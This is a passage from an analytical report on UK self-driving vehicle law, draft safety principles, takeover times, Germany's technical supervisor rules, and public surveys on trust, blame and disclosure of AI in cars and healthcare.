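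To claim immunity in court, a defendant must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. The best evidence will usually be the car's own records, but the company that controls them may prefer the court to believe she was driving. The Act lets ministers require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers, and the regulations need to ensure that defendants can get it too.

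#### Paying the victim

The compensation rules come from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which allowed the transport secretary to list vehicles as automated (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The 2024 Act replaces that list with the new authorisations.

If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. Those people have to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The user-in-charge can also claim for her own injuries, which a driver who causes a crash normally cannot do. She may lose that right if the accident was entirely her fault because she let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate, or if she had failed to install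 a safety-critical update.

This arrangement spares a victim the kind of trial that divided the blame between Tesla and the driver in Florida. The insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts, would have the long argument about software instead. But the 2018 Act would not have helped in the Florida case, because Autopilot was driver assistance. A British victim of a similar crash would have to show that the driver or the manufacturer was legally at fault, and would normally claim from the driver's insurer.

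### What happens to the company

If a car driving itself does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the Act calls it a "traffic infraction". The government can fine the self-driving entity, order it to prevent similar infractions, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It can also order the entity to put right any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users. Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as in aviation.

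Because these sanctions are civil, a car could kill someone by driving in a way that would send a human driver to prison, and nobody would have committed a driving offence. Bereaved families may find that hard to accept. But it is fairer than convicting a passenger who had no reason to watch the road, and withdrawing an authorisation could do more to prevent another death than punishing one person. Companies can still be prosecuted under general criminal law, including for corporate manslaughter, but the Law Commissions found gaps in those offences where companies withhold safety information.

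#### False or missing safety information

The Act makes it a crime for a self-driving entity or operator to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to leave out safety information that the rules or an official notice require. Both offences also cover companies still seeking approval. Prosecutors need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but the company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

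An individual can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if complete and accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

A law like this would have made it easier to prosecute Boeing over the 737 MAX, because prosecutors could have relied on misleading information about MCAS without proving fraud. But it could also make one employee a scapegoat. Ministers can require each company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated person is guilty too unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. If engineers withheld information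 from the nominated person, that person could therefore face trial while the managers who set the engineers' priorities did not.

#### Misleading marketing

Two further offences apply to marketing. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised cars, and a business commits the first offence if it uses them to promote any other car. The second offence covers any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself safely and legally. Courts must assume that an unauthorised car cannot do so, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that its car drives well enough.

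Prosecutors would not have to show that an advertisement had caused a crash, or even that anyone had believed it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A company can commit either offence from abroad if it could reasonably expect drivers in Great Britain to see the material. Tesla's old video, which said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, would be hard to defend under this law. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in November 2026, and presents the change as a way to win approval for the system there.

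The reserved terms depend on regulations. PACTS, a British transport safety charity, lists an instrument on misleading marketing among the secondary legislation it expects under the Act.

### The draft safety principles

On 17 June 2026 the government published ten draft principles for consultation. Under the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
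2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The sixth principle would also require cars to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, so a company could not justify more danger to cyclists by pointing to a fall in crashes between cars. Under the tenth, companies that compare their cars with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and conditions. Waymo's published comparison with ordinary American drivers does not meet this standard, although the department cites it as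 evidence that self-driving cars can outperform the average driver.

#### Is the standard too low or too vague?

The Act allows the government to set a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft requires only that level. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The department replies that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It adds that a higher standard would have no agreed definition and could delay cars that would save lives. A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same standard, and different British requirements could slow approval.

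The complaint that the standard is vague is stronger. In six public workshops commissioned by the department, people gave the standard moderate support but often found it ambiguous. People can agree that a car should anticipate hazards but disagree about how early it should brake for a child on the pavement. The department's answer is to judge behaviour that officials can test on roads, on tracks and in simulation. Its agencies have adapted the method that driving examiners use. Dutch regulators, who are considering a similar approach, define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

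Such tests make the standard more concrete, but a short drive with an examiner probably wouldn't reveal a rare software fault like the one that sent Waymos past school buses. A numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, would be clearer. The department rejects one for now because Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce reliable figures. This is clearly right for deaths. About five people die for every billion miles driven on British roads, so a fleet would have to cover roughly 600 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that it was no worse than average. Less serious collisions are much more common and would give useful results sooner. The government will have to publish an annual report on how authorised cars perform, and it could set a numerical target once it has the data.

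### Can the user take over in time?

The draft principles do not cover safety while control passes back to the user-in-charge, which the department says other rules will address. On 4 December 2025, the UK government (2025) had already asked for evidence on transition demands in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. This division is defensible because the principles concern how the car drives itself. But PACTS expects the main regulations to come after the safety principles, so Parliament may have to approve the safety standard before it sees the final rules on taking back control.

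Those rules will have to allow for large differences between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The median time was about four and a half seconds when they had only been watching the road and about six when they had been reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally makes the car wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop. At 70 mph, the car would travel more than 1,000 feet in that time.

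Even after taking the wheel, drivers need time before they drive well again. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Bainbridge's account of plant operators who had to take over from automation applies to the user-in-charge too.

The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission anticipated part of this objection. The requirements they discussed for a transition demand include a clear signal that reaches more than one sense, and enough time for the person to become aware of the situation. The Act also requires the car to cope if the person does not react in time, whereas the designers of the 737 MAX relied on the pilots to correct a failure. A self-driving car must handle sudden hazards itself, and should demand help mainly when it can foresee the need, for example before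 it leaves the motorway.

The weak point is what "deal safely" means on a fast road, where a car that cannot reach a hard shoulder or lay-by may have to stop in a lane and another vehicle could hit it. Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring cars to issue demands earlier, or by authorising the feature only on roads with enough safe places to stop. Testing only alert volunteers in simulators would not be enough, because people who have dozed off or fallen ill are the most likely to miss a demand.

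### What has happened since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The next day, the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government appears not to have published a response by early December. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister responsible, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament that the final statement would come before it in 2027. The law firm CMS (2026) expects the full system to operate from the second half of that year.

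Companies can carry passengers sooner, because the Act allows a separate permit for trial services. Several companies were testing cars in London in autumn 2026, aiming to start such services. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) puts the number of cars at a couple of dozen, all with a safety driver.

The government grants these permits, but a taxi-like service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. If the authority does not answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the city should be able to license these services itself. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets, and it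 heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill in a driverless car.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, allows cars without a driver in approved areas but requires each one to have a *technical supervisor*. The supervisor must be a human being, whereas Britain's licensed operator can be a company. The supervisor can work remotely and does not have to watch the car continuously, but must be able to switch off its self-driving function and approve manoeuvres the car proposes.

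For example, a broken-down lorry may block a lane so that a car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The car stops safely and proposes a way round. The supervisor may approve it only if the car's data are enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The car must refuse an instruction that would put people at risk. Under the same rule, an assistant who could not tell whether a school bus had its signals on would have to leave the car where it was.

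German regulations also require supervisors to have technical qualifications and training. The car's keeper, usually the company running the service, must make sure the supervisor's duties are carried out and must insure against the supervisor's mistakes. Victims can generally claim from the keeper without proving fault.

The German law is clearer than the British Act about what the person overseeing a driverless car must do and what information they need. But naming a supervisor makes that person easy to blame. German law sets no fixed limit on how many cars one supervisor can cover, so a company could give someone a legal duty to judge each situation without enough time to do so. Britain places the responsibility on a licensed company, which makes a moral crumple zone less likely, but its regulations do not yet specify who will respond when a car signals for help.

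## What the public knows about who is in control

Britain plans to list the company responsible for each self-driving car on a public register. The register will help the police, but a passenger who has never heard of it may still believe that the person in the front seat is responsible for the driving. Surveys can show how common such mistakes are, although most surveys about AI measure how people feel about it. These feelings are a poor guide to what people know, because someone can fear driverless cars and understand them well, or trust a hospital without knowing that it uses AI.

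### What people know

Few surveys ask questions that have a right answer. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), by the market research company JD Power, surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026. It found that 58% correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. An earlier edition (J.D. Power, 2021) asked people to choose the right description from a list of seven. If the company still uses that format, a random guess would be right one time in seven. Allowing for lucky guesses, the share of owners who knew the answer would have risen from about a third to about half. That is a large improvement in two years, but the sample leaves out people who don't own a vehicle, who are likely customers for robotaxis.

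A driver can know what full automation means and still overestimate what their own car can do. In a survey from about 2023, the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names such as Autopilot and ProPILOT to drive without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. This mistake is dangerous because a driver who makes it may stop watching the road.

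Neither question covers who may overrule a system or who is responsible for harm. JD Power expanded its questions about remote operators in 2026, but the findings it announced in June do not include the responses to those questions.

Two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 61% had heard of large language models. Only 24% had heard of robotic care assistants for hospitals and nursing homes, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Knowing who controls a technology takes much more than having heard of it, so these figures are upper limits on how many people know this.

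### What patients have noticed

The best recent survey of patients' awareness of AI in their care is a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026, reported in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026). Pew asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care. Sixteen percent said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure.

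Some of the people who answered no are probably wrong. According to federal figures, about 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for example to estimate which patients were likely to get worse. The share of patients who had encountered it may be lower, since many people rarely go to hospital and a hospital may use AI in only one department. Patients' records do not reliably show where AI played a part, so nobody can check the survey answers, and "not sure" may well be the most accurate answer most people could give.

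Even patients who had noticed AI often did not understand what it did. Among the 16% who answered yes, 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how their provider had used it, and 32% felt they understood not too well or not at all. So about one in 28 American adults reports both AI in their own care and a good understanding of how it was used. The share who actually understand it could be lower, because people were rating their own understanding.

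Driverless cars are much easier to notice, but few people have used one. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 5% said they had ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Almost everyone else gets what they know about who controls such a car from news, advertising and other people.

### Whom people trust

In the same survey, 71% of Americans said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. AAA interviewed more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025 and found that 61% were afraid of riding in a self-driving car, down from 66% a year earlier, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Thirteen percent would trust one, up from 9% (AAA's *For many Americans concept of self driving is cause for concern*).

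The share of vehicle owners who could identify full automation rose by 15 percentage points, but JD Power's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100. Trust also depended on the task. Fifty-four percent of owners had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to collect food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children.

Riding in a driverless car may increase people's trust more than knowing about the technology does. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of everyone else. Much of that gap could exist because people who already trusted the cars were more likely to try them. But according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues took 300 people for a ride in a partly automated car and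 found that their trust increased. More trust is not always better, because drivers who still have to watch the road may watch it less carefully.

Americans' trust in medical AI appears to be falling. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42% of Americans were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make health care more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. A doctor at the centre attributed the decline to the disappointment that usually follows early excitement about a technology. This explanation is plausible, but the poll did not test it.

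### Whom people want in charge

People want public authorities to have power over AI companies. In the British survey, 58% thought both an independent regulator and AI companies should be responsible for safe use, and more than 75% said it was very important for the government or regulators, not just private companies, to have safety powers. Seventy-two percent said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers (TechRound's *Public don’t trust tech companies, reports find*).

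A campaign group called SAVE-US polled residents of Austin, Dallas and Houston, and at least 80% in each city supported making companies report all collisions to government agencies, according to FOX 4's *Poll*. Federal rules already require companies to report many crashes, so the poll may show that people want stricter reporting, or that they do not know about the present rules. SAVE-US could have distinguished between these explanations by describing the rules before asking the question.

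None of these surveys directly covers who has the authority to decide. The closest British finding is that 64% of respondents worried that AI in cancer detection would lead to overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgement. This suggests that people want a doctor involved, but it doesn't show whether they think the doctor's decision should stand when the software has the better record. Researchers could usefully describe a specific disagreement to respondents, give both sides' error rates, and ask whose decision should take effect.

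### Why understanding lags behind use

One explanation, which the British figures support, is that AI often works unseen inside familiar services. In 2024, nearly everyone in Britain had heard of driverless cars, though hardly anyone had ridden in one. Few people had heard of the software that was already assessing loans and welfare claims. The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes the difference to media coverage. The figures cover only eight technologies, too few to prove this, but the pattern is hard to explain if people learn about AI mainly by using it.

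The public may also know little about who is in control because companies and hospitals keep information to themselves. There is good evidence that they do. Seven driverless-vehicle companies, for example, refused to disclose how often remote assistants help their cars. Publishing such figures might improve public understanding, but that is still conjecture. Most of the people who told Pew that a provider had used AI in their care did not feel they understood it well, so knowing that AI was involved is not enough.

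Of the explanations for public confusion about who is in control, misleading product names have the best experimental support. The name "Autopilot" alone led more American drivers to think they could take their hands off the wheel. But names cannot explain much outside cars, because a patient who has never been told about a piece of software has not been misled by its name.

The idea that AI changes faster than news and schooling can keep up is mostly conjecture, though it is plausible, since a software update can alter a car overnight. Nobody seems to have tested whether people's beliefs about a product become less accurate after an update, and JD Power's results show that knowledge can grow quickly too. Schooling in general seems unlikely to solve the problem. In the Pew survey, 25% of people with a postgraduate degree had noticed AI in their care, compared with 11% of those with a high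 school diploma or less, but the postgraduates were no less likely to be unsure (48% compared with 46%).

### The reaction to Waymo's testimony

People can also underestimate what a machine does by itself. On 4 February 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines. According to Carscoops, he said the assistants "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles". TechYes (2026) reports that many outlets still covered the testimony as though Waymo had revealed "some terrible secret", and that Waymo began defending itself.

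Waymo had publicly described the basics of its remote assistance in a 2024 blog post, with an example of a car sending a question about a closed lane. The new information was where some of the assistants worked. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey described the use of remote assistants as "largely unknown to the public" before its investigation. That may be true even though the information was available, and if so, it is a good example of how little a company blog post does to inform people.

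It is less clear how many outlets misreported the testimony as an admission of remote driving. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) described workers "guiding" the cars in difficult situations. Even the hostile headline of Daily Caller News Foundation's *Self-Driving Cars In ‘Difficult Driving Situations’ Are Guided By Random Filipinos Overseas* used the word "guided". Both are literally accurate, but a reader could easily picture a worker in Manila steering the car, especially since "guided" can mean steered, as in "guided missile". No published survey shows how many readers drew that conclusion.

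Mistaking remote assistants for remote drivers matters because it leads people to focus on slow connections and foreign driving licences instead of wrong answers from assistants, like the one that sent a car past the school bus in Austin. Tesla's robotaxi staff can drive a car remotely at low speed, so a statement about remote assistants that is true of one company may be false of another, which makes the subject harder for the public to follow.

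### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Beliefs about control affect blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people stories about a car that kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control. One drives and the other supervises, and is supposed to step in if the driver makes an error. In some stories, the supervisor wrongly takes over from a driver who was on a safe course. Participants blamed whichever had made the error, human or machine. In others, the driver heads for the pedestrian and the supervisor fails to intervene, so both are at fault. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was driving or supervising.

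The researchers repeated the experiment several times. The table gives the extra blame on the human when both made mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Participants | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| Short crash stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| Crash stories, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| A choice between hitting one pedestrian and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
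| Newspaper articles, nationally representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The result went in the same direction every time, but its size varied. In the national sample, which is the best guide to a jury pool, participants gave the human about 68 points of blame and the machine about 66. Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In one version, they gave a fully automated car about 76 points and a car that did the same driving under human supervision about 60.

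Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with carmakers and that national safety rules should set the standards instead. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, argued in *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, that regulation might be needed to correct the public's "under-reaction". A difference of under three points is weak support for that conclusion. The Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla, but it also awarded punitive damages against the company. One better reason for national rules is that juries act only after somebody has been hurt.

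Some later experiments seem to contradict this result, mostly because they asked about different situations. In a study by Liu and colleagues, participants assigned more blame for crashes caused by the automation than for crashes caused by the driver. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants judged identical accidents involving either an automated car or a human-driven one, and blamed the automated car more in five of six scenarios. The result reversed in the sixth, where a human driver could more easily have foreseen the accident. People can blame a machine heavily when it errs alone and still shift some of its blame to a human who was sharing control.

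*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) is a more direct challenge. Its three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a rule or norm, whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. People may therefore hold a machine to human standards once they see it as acting for itself. This explanation fits a finding by Zhai and colleagues, summarised in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), that participants held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought humans had less control.

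In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants understood that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed the driver most. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing Elish's moral crumple zone. It suggests that explaining the limits of human attention to a jury may not be enough to protect an operator.

Experiments about doctors instead measure how reasonable participants think the doctor's conduct was. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier American experiment on a harmed cancer patient and added a sample of doctors in Germany, where court-appointed experts have much of the influence that juries have in the United States. American adults rated a doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation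 of standard care at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness, and one who rejected it at 4.74. German doctors gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings in both countries. Experts may therefore be influenced by an AI's recommendation at least as much as lay jurors are.

How the doctor works with the software also affects blame. In an experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the flag, but 53% faulted one who read it both before and after, although the patient suffered the same harm. A second reading might catch some bleeds, but a hospital could also adopt it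 mainly to look careful in court. The radiologist who read the scan twice also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra reading or the independent opinion reduced the blame.

### Laws that require doctors to tell patients

Seventy-two percent of Americans in the Pew survey thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care. The answers varied with the task.

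| Task for AI | Patients should be told | No need to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explain laboratory results | 80% | 11% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% |

A California law in force since January 2025 covers only a small part of this list. If a clinic uses generative AI to write or speak a message about a patient's health, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. The law does not require a hospital to mention software that analyses scans, and it exempts any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. California treats a professional's review as a substitute for telling the patient, much as American device law treats it as a substitute for FDA regulation. The exemption saves patients from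 pointless notices if the review is careful, but they cannot tell whether it was.

Texas went further in 2025, requiring practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell their patients that they use it. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment no later than the day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. It is unknown whether patients understand more as a result of these laws. Pew's published results do not compare Texans with other Americans, and a provider could satisfy a disclosure rule with a sentence on an admission form that nobody reads.

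*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* points out that health systems have no standard way to report AI use to patients. A notice that a hospital "uses AI" would tell someone with a head injury almost nothing. A more useful notice would say that software had checked the scan and a radiologist had made the decision, and whether the two agreed. There is a case for leaving out scheduling software, even though 56% want to know about it, because patients notified about everything may ignore the notices about diagnosis.

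Disclosure also does not give patients a choice. In the Pew survey, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say. A right to refuse would be simple to offer for note-taking software, but harder in a screening programme that had replaced its second radiologists with AI, because it would need to keep enough radiologists for everyone who refused.

### Citizens' juries and consultations

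In a citizens' jury, a small, varied group of people questions experts for several days and then gives its conclusions. In 2019 two British juries, each with 18 members, spent five days considering whether an AI system should be accurate or easy to explain when it could not be both. The cases were stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. Jurors preferred the more accurate system in the two medical cases, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

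In the British survey of 2024, 61% said that information about how AI made a decision would make them more comfortable. But jurors who had to give up some accuracy to get that information often decided that it was not worth it in medicine. The juries were part of a project by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, and they had some influence on the 2020 guidance, which was not a new law but tells organisations to adapt explanations to the setting. The jurors' reasons were more useful to the regulator than a percentage, although 36 people cannot represent a country.

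Consultations reach more people but mostly hear from those with a strong interest. In August 2023 California's utilities commission listened to more than six hours of public comment on driverless taxis in San Francisco. City officials had objected that the taxis blocked fire engines. The comments did not change the decision, and the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours. Two months later a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits. The commission could have heard everyone and still been right to approve the service, but it had no good answer for residents who asked what would have changed its mind.

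The British government's consultation on safety principles has not yet produced a final text, so its effect is unknown. Public workshops held beforehand showed that people found "careful and competent" ambiguous, but the draft kept the phrase. Timing limits what a consultation can achieve. Utah's medical board learned of the prescription trial only after it had started, and the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software without asking for comments.

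### What to leave to experts

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) argues that decisions about AI need people's perspectives alongside the expertise of policymakers and developers, but that does not mean a vote should settle how a system divides each task between human and machine. In a University of Texas at Austin survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. However, people in simulators can take many seconds to take over, and a robotaxi passenger may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive. Giving that passenger a steering wheel could make the car more dangerous. Engineers can test for this danger, which a survey of people's preferences can't measure.

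Experts also have to revise such decisions often. A screening programme may need to recalibrate its software for a new X-ray machine, and it cannot assemble a jury each time. Most people would reasonably prefer to leave the recalibration to somebody qualified.

Experts also make mistakes, though. Boeing's engineers and the FAA approved MCAS on the assumption that pilots could do more than ordinary crews could. Technical settings can also hide choices on which engineers have no special authority. In breast screening, a specialist can estimate how many cancers each threshold would miss and how many healthy women it would recall, but the women who attend should decide how many recalls are worth one earlier diagnosis. A citizens' jury could decide this once and leave the calibration to the specialists.
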